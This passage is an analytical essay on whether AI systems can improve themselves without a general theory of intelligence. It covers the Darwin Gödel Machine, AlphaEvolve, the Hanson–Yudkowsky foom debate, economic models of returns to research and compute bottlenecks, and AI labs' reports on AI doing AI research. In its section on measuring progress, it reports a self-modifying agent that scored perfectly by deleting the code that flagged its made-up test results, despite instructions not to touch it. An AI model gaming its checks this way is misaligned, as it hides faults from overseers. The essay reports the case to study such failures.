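The rule for picking parents gives weak agents a real chance of being chosen. An agent that solves half its tasks but already has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.1. An agent that solves 30% and has no offspring gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

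Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible and fairly ordinary. Agents became able to view a few lines of a file, replace a piece of text, make several attempts at a problem, and have a language model choose the best attempt.

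The controls are more informative than the headline figures. (The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from the ones above.)

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

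When the original agent made every change, the score still rose from 20% to 39%. So about 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain didn't depend on the improver getting better, and only the other 11 are evidence of recursive self-improvement. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because even with 200 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, though three repeat runs on Polyglot gave similar results. There is also some direct evidence that the agents got better at making agents. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change.

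The bottom row shows the results without an archive. If each agent replaces the last, a bad change makes every later change harder, and the system barely improves. With the archive, it can go back to an older agent or continue from a mediocre one. Two changes on the way to the best SWE-bench agent temporarily lowered the score. This partly answers the worry that intelligence is like a bomb, because a search that keeps its failures can get through short stretches without improvement, though perhaps not long ones.

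The gains carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first SWE-bench agent scored 19% and the best one 59.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues moved the best Polyglot agent to two other models, its advantage over the first agent shrank to 1.3 and 1.2 percentage points. They count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but each gain is only about three more exercises out of 225.

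The system improved how its agents used a language model that other people had built, but it didn't change the model, the tests, or the rules for running the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could rewrite the script that trains its model, but they left this out because training is so expensive. The result counts against the idea that a series of improvements requires proof or a general theory, though the series was fairly short and all of it concerned programming.

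### AlphaEvolve and later systems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved part of the process Google uses to train its models. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to vary some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user typically supplies. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer writes the evaluator, the instructions, and a first version of the code, and the system keeps only correct programs that rank near the top.

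*Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math* reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which freed 0.7% of Google's total computing resources that would otherwise have sat idle. AlphaEvolve also found better ways to split up large matrices, which made multiplying them 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that Google had also used it in chip design. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) said the system's algorithms were in use across critical parts of the company's infrastructure, though this is the company's own account.

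AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it helped to train its own successors. A calculation that becomes 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that reduced the whole training time by only 1%, the calculation can't have taken up much more than 5% of it, and even making the calculation instant would have saved only about 5%. AlphaEvolve would have to find many such improvements in different places to make a large difference to training, and they would reduce the cost of training Gemini without making it more intelligent.

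*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes Meta's system for similar work. The system made some of the company's production code 1.5 to 2 times faster and cut the time needed to develop such code from weeks to hours. Human experts might have thought of the main trick themselves, but finding the exact settings takes a lot of trial and error. In both systems, people chose the target and defined success.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a problem, instead of between rounds of testing. It edits the code around its language model and leaves the model unchanged. The Huxley-Gödel Machine still needs tests, but it judges an agent partly by its descendants' scores, because an agent that scores well may produce descendants that score poorly.

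Hyperagents goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine by removing one of its fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that its agents can also edit the procedure that produces modifications, and that this led to gains in more than one field. But a better procedure for proposing changes doesn't supply a standard for judging them.

### Deciding what counts as better

The best defence of the necessity premise is that empirical search always needs a measure of "better". The Cornish engineers measured the water raised per bushel of coal, which mattered to them whatever the correct theory of heat was. Nobody has a comparable measure for general intelligence. Without a theory, developers can only use tests, and a long enough search will exploit any flaws in them. On this view, the test scores of a system improved without a theory keep rising after its abilities have stopped improving.

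SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that the Darwin Gödel Machine used, shows how this could happen. Zhang and colleagues chose it because people had already checked that every problem was solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, the ones that models often failed. At least 82 of those (59.4%), or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

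The faults don't account for the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains, since its first and last agents used the same language model and faced problems from the same set. They would matter much more in a longer search. An agent that solved every problem correctly might still fail the tests on about a sixth of them. To raise its score further, the search would have to favour changes that helped the agent guess the faulty tests' unstated requirements or remember answers from training.

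A search can also find changes that raise the score without fixing the problem. Zhang and colleagues used a version of their system to try to fix a fault in which the language model falsely reported that it had run software tests and that they had all passed. Their program inserted markers into the record whenever an agent used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was making up the tool's output. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications in its line of descent, by removing the code that recorded the markers. The fault was still there, but the scoring program could no longer detect it. The researchers had told the agent not to change the markers and had hidden the scoring code from it. Another agent made real progress on the fault but scored 1.67 out of 2, so a search based on the score alone would have chosen the agent that removed the marker code.

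Even a fair test can mislead by chance. Suppose a system tries 80 changes whose true effects average zero and are typically about one percentage point in either direction, and tests each on 200 problems. Random variation in which problems are drawn adds an error of about 3.5 points to each result. On average, the change that scores best will appear to add almost nine points but actually add less than one.

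People can deal with all of these problems to some extent without a theory of intelligence. OpenAI's auditors found the faulty tests by examining them. Zhang and colleagues caught the cheating agent by looking at what it had changed. Anyone can retest a winning system on fresh problems to check whether it won by luck. It's also unclear how much a theory would help. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is exact and completely general, but nobody can calculate a score from it.

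The measurement problem is also much worse for some goals than others. Google wants its matrix multiplication to be correct and fast, and an evaluator can check both directly. SWE-bench is a stand-in for coding ability, which is a stand-in for the ability to improve AI, and each substitution leaves more room for error. Choosing the measure can be hard even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

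So the defence gives good reason to expect uneven progress, with quick gains where people or machines can easily check the results and slow or illusory gains elsewhere. It doesn't show that the gains will end. To show that, a sceptic would have to argue that AI research depends on abilities that nobody can test well enough to improve, and that better AI systems could not help design better tests.

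### Whether a system has to know itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose instead that an AI system can sustain recursive self-improvement only if it can simulate its own workings and change itself based on what it finds. They call this requirement the introspection threshold.

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann wondered why machines usually make things simpler than themselves while living things do not. He suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines at least as complex as themselves. He designed a self-reproducing machine to show that this was possible. One part builds whatever a blueprint describes, another copies blueprints, and a controller uses both to build a new machine and attach a copy of its blueprint.

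Zhang, Yuan and Zhang translate this into software with a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Kleene showed that for any computable procedure that turns one program into another, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. If the procedure is "simulate this program for a limited time, evaluate the result and rewrite the program accordingly," then by the theorem some program does this to itself.

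Kleene's theorem shows that introspective programs exist, but not that a self-improving system has to be one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang present the threshold as a conjecture. They do prove that a self-contained program must include a description of itself to have complete control over its own modification. They also say that crossing the threshold would not guarantee better performance, and that the view that current language models fall short of it comes from an assessment of the models' design, not from the theorem.

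Their evidence is that self-improvement tends to level off. When language models criticise and revise their own answers, the gains often stop after a few attempts, and without outside feedback the revisions can make the answers worse. Models that train on the output of earlier models may gradually lose the variety in the original data. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang add that even the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on outside benchmarks.

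This evidence fits a simpler explanation, which is that the systems that level off quickly lack reliable feedback. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no complete model of itself, but it had test results, and it kept improving for much longer. Its agents could read their own code, and a language model diagnosed their failures from the logs. This partial self-knowledge probably helped. But the system found out how a modified agent would behave by running it. A working copy behaves exactly as the original program would, and copying a program doesn't require understanding it.

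Von Neumann's machine also copies its blueprint without interpreting it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang themselves explain that random changes to such blueprints can produce evolution, which can lead to more sophisticated machines. Bacteria have evolved in a similar way for billions of years. Each carries a description of itself in its DNA, but none simulates itself or predicts what a mutation will do. Improvements still accumulate because the bacteria that work better leave more descendants.

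A self-improving process doesn't have to be self-contained. Human scientists depend on experiments, colleagues and instruments, and science still builds on itself. Similarly, an AI system that designs its successor can use the successor's training code and test results without fully understanding its own mind.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't show that self-improvement needs a single general theory of intelligence. The self-knowledge in question is a program's description of itself, which could be billions of numbers long and apply to nothing else.

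### If the theory is missing, or does not exist

The sceptic now faces a dilemma, because the two versions of the no-theory premise cause different problems.

If there is a theory and nobody has found it yet, as Allen and Greaves thought, the sceptic has to defend the access premise. That means identifying something that human scientists can do and AI systems can't, at a time when AI companies report that their systems already do a growing share of their research. It isn't enough to say that finding the theory takes intelligence and that nobody can improve intelligence without the theory, because people would also have to start without the theory, so it must be possible to discover it from there.

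Simon and colleagues consider the objection that it is pointless for people to work on a theory of deep learning because AI will understand itself before they do. They think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory, and they expect breakthroughs to come, at least for a while, from human scientists working with AI. Even if they are right, this doesn't support the access premise, because the theory would still arrive and AI systems could then use it.

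If no general theory of intelligence exists, the access premise holds but the necessity premise is doubtful, because evolution produced human minds and developers produced today's AI systems without one. The same problem arises if a theory exists but is too difficult for anyone to discover, since neither evolution nor the developers relied on it.

A sceptic could argue that a theory is needed only above human level. The history of evolution doesn't rule this out, but the sceptic has to explain why the need would begin there. One possible reason is that language models learn largely from human writing, and there is no superhuman writing for them to learn from. That is a shortage of data rather than theory, though, and AlphaGo Zero overcame the same shortage in Go, where every game has a clear result.

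## Whether many separate improvements can produce accelerating growth

A sceptic can accept that AI systems will keep improving without a general theory of intelligence and still doubt that any one of them will race ahead of the rest. The economist Robin Hanson has defended roughly this view, the most modest of the sceptic's conclusions, since 2008 because he doubts that a powerful general theory of intelligence exists.

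Hanson thinks economic growth could become much faster, but he doubts that it will happen through a local explosion, in which one AI project outgrows everyone else. The blog post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, will probably go through a transition in the next few centuries and may then double every few months. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of the local scenario. A small team and a single AI system start with a tiny share of the world's resources, find one big innovation in the architecture of AI software, apply it to their system, and soon outgrow everyone else.

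### Many small tools

In *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson lists subjects where good general theories imply that nobody will ever predict the details with little effort. Finance theory implies that hardly anyone can forecast the price of a particular share, because the forecast would be worth a fortune. There seems to be no general way to break all codes, so codebreakers must learn a lot about particular codes. Evolutionary theory explains ecosystems in outline, but a biologist who wants to know which beetles live in a certain wood still has to go and look.

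Hanson thinks intelligence belongs on this list. Like Tooby, he thinks brains are clever mainly because they contain many specialised tools, and he adds that they use several for each task. Useful software is similar. The architecture that organises the tools matters somewhat, but less than having more and better tools. If so, there may be no powerful theory that would give an overwhelming advantage to whoever found it first.

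Some of his examples are weaker comparisons, because traders and codemakers work against anyone trying to predict them. But ecosystems are complicated without anyone trying to make them so, and intelligence could be like that.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, enormous jump in one AI's ability. In a 2010 post, Hanson imagines geniuses who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities, use it to design a perfect one, and grow rich enough to conquer the world. He argues that nobody worries about this because cities work well mostly by getting lots of details right. New York took shape in the days of horses and typewriters, and nobody fully understands why it works. He thinks minds are also full of parts that depend on one another, so they improve gradually too.

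Hanson's historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, years before most people had seen a computer. Despite its plan for self-improvement and a head start in perhaps the most important technology of the century, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

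Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead, including "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Suppose two laboratories each attempt 100 small improvements, and each attempt has an even chance of working. Each laboratory will make about 50 improvements, and one will lead the other by 15 or more in only about one race in 25. If the whole improvement depends on a single attempt with an even chance, then half the time one laboratory will get all of it and the other none. Leaks also narrow the gap, because a laboratory that is behind can copy.

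This example leaves out feedback. Hanson's list also includes cumulative advantage, where winning one round helps a competitor win the next. Yudkowsky suggested adding "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why Engelbart's team didn't take over the world, although human brains had.

### A few insights that matter most

Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents, but left their brains as they were. Yudkowsky argues that science has the same limitation. People have learned better ways to think, but they haven't redesigned the brain that does the thinking. An AI system that improved its own learning algorithm would change the thing that makes the improvements. He compares this with reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends $10 of interest each year keeps receiving $10, while someone who buys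 more bonds with it receives a little more each year.

He also expects some discoveries to matter far more than others. Calculus, for example, made many physics problems easier at once. Our ancestors' brains only had to triple in size to reach human intelligence, so he infers that improving brains did not get steadily harder along the way, even though evolution has no insight.

Hanson explains the same history differently. He thinks our mental tools are not very different from those of other primates, but different enough to let us pass innovations on to one another. He attributes the takeoff to a large population sharing its discoveries. This seems at least partly right. But human culture was not enough for the chimpanzees raised in human homes, so a fairly small change in brain design had enormous consequences. That is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, though the consequences took tens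 of thousands of years to appear.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends a more extreme version of the view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks intelligence has an undiscovered "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a roughly uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. The same brain design lets people learn to farm, do science and run companies. He thinks that once an AI based on this core does anything impressive, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. He guesses that training a human-level version would take about one gaming graphics card.

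Byrnes expects a sudden local takeoff even without recursive self-improvement. If he is right, a few people could make the decisive discovery before anyone else noticed, and the number of small improvements their rivals had made would matter little. To the objection that somebody would have made this discovery already, he replies that simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, can take a surprisingly long time to find.

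Even if the core can be described briefly, the remaining work could still take a long time. The basic design of today's language models fits in a few pages, but thousands of people have spent years turning it into current systems. A new kind of AI would also probably work badly before it worked well, and if the early versions were useful, other laboratories would have time to notice and copy them. Byrnes replies in effect that the early versions would not be useful, because most of the work comes before the system can do anything that existing AI can't. We know from the cortex that a very capable learning algorithm exists, but we can't infer from it how the usefulness of partial copies would grow.

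Byrnes's scenario depends on a compact account of intelligence that someone could build from, and Hanson doubts that there is one. If there isn't, sceptics have a good reply to Byrnes, but they may not if the account just hasn't been found yet.

### How lumpy AI progress has been

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson defended his view with evidence from other fields. He said that citation patterns and research on innovation suggest that innovation consists mostly of many little things. He also said that even an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in a complicated environment.

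Researchers have since measured the size of individual improvements in language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) asks how much less computing power a model needs to reach a given performance because of better methods. Most of the innovations it tests gave small savings. Together they saved less than a factor of ten, which was roughly 10% of the total improvement at the scale of 2023's models. Two changes account for 88%:

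- Developers replaced LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time, with transformers, which can process all the words in a passage together during training.
- Developers changed how they divided computing power between the size of the network and the amount of training text. An earlier rule favoured bigger networks, and a later one, named after DeepMind's model Chinchilla, favoured more text.

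These percentages are shares of the logarithm of the gain, because savings multiply. If better methods had cut the necessary computing power by a factor of 1,000, the 88% share would be a factor of about 440 and the 12% share a factor of about 2.3.

This looks much lumpier than we would expect from Hanson's account, but the 88% depends on extrapolating from smaller experiments to the scale of 2023. Both big changes save proportionally more computing power in larger models, so their share would be lower at a smaller scale. The figure also depends on what counts as one innovation, since the transformer combined several ideas that other researchers had already published.

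Neither the transformer nor DeepMind's rule for dividing computing power produced a local explosion. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and within a few years practically every leading laboratory was using it. DeepMind published its rule too. Big innovations do happen in AI, but they give one project a lasting lead only if rivals can't copy them.

Developers may share less in future. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a company can keep a discovery secret, or make one that works only with its own data, hardware and software. The paper's basic model assumes that everyone benefits from better methods. Even if only some progress is shared, the paper expects smaller developers to catch up eventually, but an intelligence explosion might be over before then.

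People still disagree about whether the evidence favours Yudkowsky or Hanson. Yudkowsky can point to Cyc, a project in which people wrote common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson defended it in their debate, while Yudkowsky thought that even a huge amount of hand-written knowledge would achieve nothing without good learning algorithms. Fairly general learning methods have since been far more successful than Cyc. In 2017 Yudkowsky also claimed AlphaGo Zero's success at Go as evidence for his side, because its design was so simple. Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, but lacked one simple tool that did everything.

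Hanson can point out that no small team has pulled far ahead of everyone else. Building language models took enormous amounts of money, hardware and human writing, and several companies did it at about the same time. Byrnes says that most AI safety researchers now consider the old foom story somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified, though he disagrees with them.

So far Yudkowsky seems to have been closer to right about how general the successful methods would be, and Hanson about how widely the gains would spread. This doesn't settle their main disagreement, which was about what happens when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.

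### When small gains add up and when they multiply

Small improvements can produce accelerating growth if they compound and speed up the search for further improvements. A hundred improvements of 2% make a system about 7.2 times better if each one improves the whole system (1.02^100 ≈ 7.2). Suppose each improvement would take the original system a week to find, and the system's research speed rises in proportion to its ability. The hundred improvements would then take about 44 weeks instead of 100, and the last would take about a day.

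But 2% improvements to separate parts add up to much less. If research consists of a hundred tasks that each take 1% of the time, a hundred improvements that each make a different task 2% faster make the whole job only 2% faster. If intelligence is a bundle of narrow tools, as Hanson thinks, many improvements to it could be like this.

AI systems have both kinds of improvement. A better way to train a network can help with everything the network does, while a better tool for viewing files helps only when someone needs to view a file. These calculations also assume that the hundredth improvement is as easy to find as the first, which is usually false.

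### Returns to research

How quickly improvements get harder is described by r, the returns to research, which is the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In *New report*, which announces his 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky similarly describes the key issue as "sustained reinvestable returns on cognitive investments".

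If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done doubles capability twice. Doubling capability once therefore requires multiplying cumulative effort by the square root of two, or by 2^(1/r) in general. So each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. But if research effort grows in step with capability, the laboratory also works twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

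Here are the waiting times in months, if the first doubling takes a year:

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 192 |

When r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so capability still grows without limit, but only linearly.

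One laboratory's lead can widen even if every improvement is small, provided r is above 1 and rivals learn little from its work. Suppose r is 2, a rival is six months behind, and neither laboratory learns anything from the other. When the rival is at the start of the table, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. When the leader reaches month 35, it is about four times as capable, though the gap is still six months. Hanson stresses that a team starting with a tiny share of the world's researchers would also have to overcome that disadvantage.

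The philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the idea of a coming singularity, objects that good ideas get harder to find. Computer chips are a standard example. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Whether that figure counts against an intelligence explosion depends on how much progress those researchers made. Transistor counts doubled about twenty times over the period, while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times. That gives an r of roughly 5, well above the threshold of 1, even though ideas got much harder to find.

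Another of Thorstad's objections is harder to answer with this example. He argues that exponential improvements in hardware have often brought only linear improvements in what computers can do. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double research effort. If r is 5, each doubling needs to raise research effort by only about 15% for the next doubling to arrive as quickly. But if each doubling adds the same amount to research effort, the percentage gain will eventually fall below 15%, and progress will slow.

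Whether many separate improvements produce accelerating growth depends on how much research speeds up as AI systems improve, which nobody can work out from transistor counts or chess ratings. Ord's example of the Elo scale shows that the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Thorstad is right that hardware gains may add little intelligence, but a linear rise in test scores is not enough to show that they do little to speed up research.

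### Growth that cannot reach infinity

Ord examines what happens when r is above 1. He starts from a standard economic model in which the rate of progress is δ × L^λ × A^(1−β). The symbols mean the following:

- A is the technology's level, which for AI is often its efficiency.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each one is.
- λ (lambda) measures crowding. If it is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work.
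- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. An AI that is twice as efficient lets a laboratory run twice as many copies, so L grows in proportion to A. The rate of progress is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Ord calls this exponent r, but the r in the table above is λ/β in this model. Both numbers exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. For instance, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

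Taken literally, this model predicts that A will reach infinity by a fixed date whenever the exponent is above 1. In the r = 2 column of the table, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Ord thinks this result depends on treating self-improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in steps, and each step takes time, which he calls the generation time. A laboratory may need months to train a model before that model can help with the next one.

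Suppose each generation's gain is the square of its capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 6, then 42, then 1,806. In a continuous model, capability would reach infinity by a fixed date under this rule. That can't happen if every generation takes at least a month, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date. Ord proves that growth of this kind reaches infinity by a fixed date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough.

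He considers that very unlikely. He thinks growth is more likely to speed up while AI shortens each generation, settle into a fast exponential when the generations can't get much shorter, and finally level off. Like Thorstad, he thinks physical limits will stop the process at some point, but a great deal of progress could come first. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would give the world a decade of ordinary AI progress every year.

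Ord also warns that measurements over a limited range can't prove that an explosion will or won't happen, because returns may rise or fall later. An estimate of r above 1 is evidence for an explosion, and an estimate below 1 is evidence against it. Another gap in his model matters to the sceptics. When A stands for efficiency, the model describes a growing number of equally capable researchers, and Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not make current designs good at work that no program can score.

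### Bottlenecks

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. Suppose AI makes nine tenths of research work ten times faster and doesn't speed up the other tenth. A job that took 100 hours would then take 9 + 10 = 19 hours, a speedup of about 5.3 times. Even if AI did the nine tenths instantly, the other 10 hours would remain, so the job could never get more than ten times faster.

This limits the speed of research, not how capable AI can become, but it can still end an explosion. Once research can't get any faster, research effort no longer grows as capability does. Even with r = 2, each doubling would then take about 1.4 times as long as the last. AI systems could avoid this only by speeding up the remaining tenth or eliminating it.

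Computing power is the most likely bottleneck in a software-only explosion. A laboratory can run more and more AI researchers as they become more efficient, but they must all test their ideas on the same computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study how far researchers' work can replace computing power in research, which they measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

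The table shows how total research effort changes when labour grows and computing power stays fixed. Labour and computing power start with equal weight.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is below 1, extra researchers soon make almost no difference. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, labour can replace enough computing power that an explosion is possible whenever r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the r required also depends on labour's weight, and with the equal weights in the table, r would have to be above 2.

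Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. If computing power and researchers can easily replace each other, a laboratory will use much more computing power per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. In their basic model, σ is 2.58, so a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing goes with about 2.6% more research computing per employee. A σ this high would make an intelligence explosion possible.

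Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, and these experiments get more expensive as the models grow. This gives an estimated σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

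The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one laboratory for one year. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, so they warn that the estimate from their experiments model could be badly wrong.

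The basic model's estimate isn't stable either. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating the price of computing. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between a bottleneck and a possible explosion. Its standard error is 0.10, so it is not clearly different from 1.

A related problem is that some improvements deliver their full benefit only with more hardware. Suppose an old design's loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computing power, and a new design's is proportional to C^(−0.06), with equal losses at one unit. To match an old model that used a million units, the new design needs 100,000, or one-tenth as much. To match one that used a trillion, it needs ten billion, or one-hundredth as much. The benefits of the two big innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic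 Progress in AI* also grew with computing power.

Past progress in methods may overstate what software could achieve alone, because computing budgets were growing too. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, a software-only explosion depends on the gains from better methods when the computing budget stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. AI researchers might then discover far better algorithms but have to wait for more chips before benefiting much from them. Leading laboratories already have enormous computing budgets, but they couldn't count on the compute savings from better algorithms growing as they had before.

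### What a missing theory would change

The lack of a single general theory of intelligence could make research less efficient without changing r. Suppose every improvement takes ten times as much work without such a theory. If the laboratory starts with the same research effort, every waiting time in the table of doublings becomes ten times longer, but each doubling still takes 0.71 times as long as the last when r is 2. Growth would still accelerate, but from a much slower starting pace, which could matter a great deal to people at the time.

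The lack of a theory would lower r only if it became a bigger handicap as AI improved. This could happen if systems became so tangled that each change was more likely than the last to break something else. Hanson's picture of minds as collections of interdependent parts makes this plausible, but he doesn't show that it happens fast enough to bring r below 1. Any estimate of r from the history of AI already includes the effects of working without a theory, because AI developers have never had one. Ideas can also get harder to find when there is a good theory. Chip designers had an excellent theory of semiconductors and still needed 18 times as many researchers.

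Understanding could ease the computing bottleneck more directly, though no theory would remove the time needed to build a chip factory. If researchers can predict how a method will work at full size from a test one thousandth as large, they can run a thousand useful experiments with the computing power that one full-size experiment would use. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, the advantage would have to keep growing as AI systems got better at predicting from small tests. Researchers don't need a general account of intelligence to gain some of this advantage. Scaling laws already provide part of it, and better predictions about training would provide more.

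The lack of a general theory matters most for who gets ahead. If intelligence has no compact core to discover, a small team is much less likely to overtake everyone else with one idea. But a large laboratory could still increase its lead through thousands of small improvements if the returns from them stayed high, it had enough computing power, and its rivals couldn't copy its findings or discover them independently.

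## What AI systems doing AI research have shown so far

AI companies now use AI for much of the research behind their next systems. Their results are evidence about whether AI systems can improve AI without a general theory of intelligence, and whether the improvements compound.

As late as the end of November 2025, El Louadi (2025) claimed in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI design had ever shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. He wrote that experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two. He also wrote that people had thought of every major advance since 2023, and that even in systems that evolve by trial and error, people decided what to search through and how to score the results.

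Some of his results were almost inevitable given how he measured progress. One chart shows AI progress from 2012 to 2025 as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. He calculated that line from the growth in training compute, using a scaling law to predict how far the loss would fall, so it would look the same whether or not AI systems had been finding better methods. Another chart shows research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models got close to the top.

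The claim that improvement levels off after a cycle or two was also too strong, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had already kept improving for far longer. El Louadi's claim about human control was better supported, since people had chosen that system's tests and supplied its language model.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

Anthropic published the most detailed figures since then in its June 2026 essay on AI that builds itself. The company sells Claude, and outsiders can't check most of these figures.

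| What Anthropic measured | Result | Who or what judged it | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code merged into its codebase that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Software that attributes lines of code to Claude | Set the goals, directed Claude and reviewed code |
| Research staff's output compared with having no AI | About 4 times as much in March 2026 | The staff themselves (median of 130) | Chose and ran the projects |
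| How much faster Claude can make code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | A timer and fixed correctness checks | Chose the task and the checks |
| Success in the most open-ended coding sessions | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Claude | Brought the problem |
| How often Claude proposes a better next step than a researcher did | 51% for the best model of November 2025, 64% for that of April 2026 | Claude, which could see how the session ended | Ran the original session |

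The training-code test is the clearest evidence on whether self-improvement needs a theory. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, which is simple empirical search. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a 52-fold speedup on this test does not show that the company can train its real models 52 times faster.

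For its comparison of next steps, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already good, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. Claude is evidently getting better at spotting mistakes, but the comparison doesn't show that it has better judgement than the people it works with.

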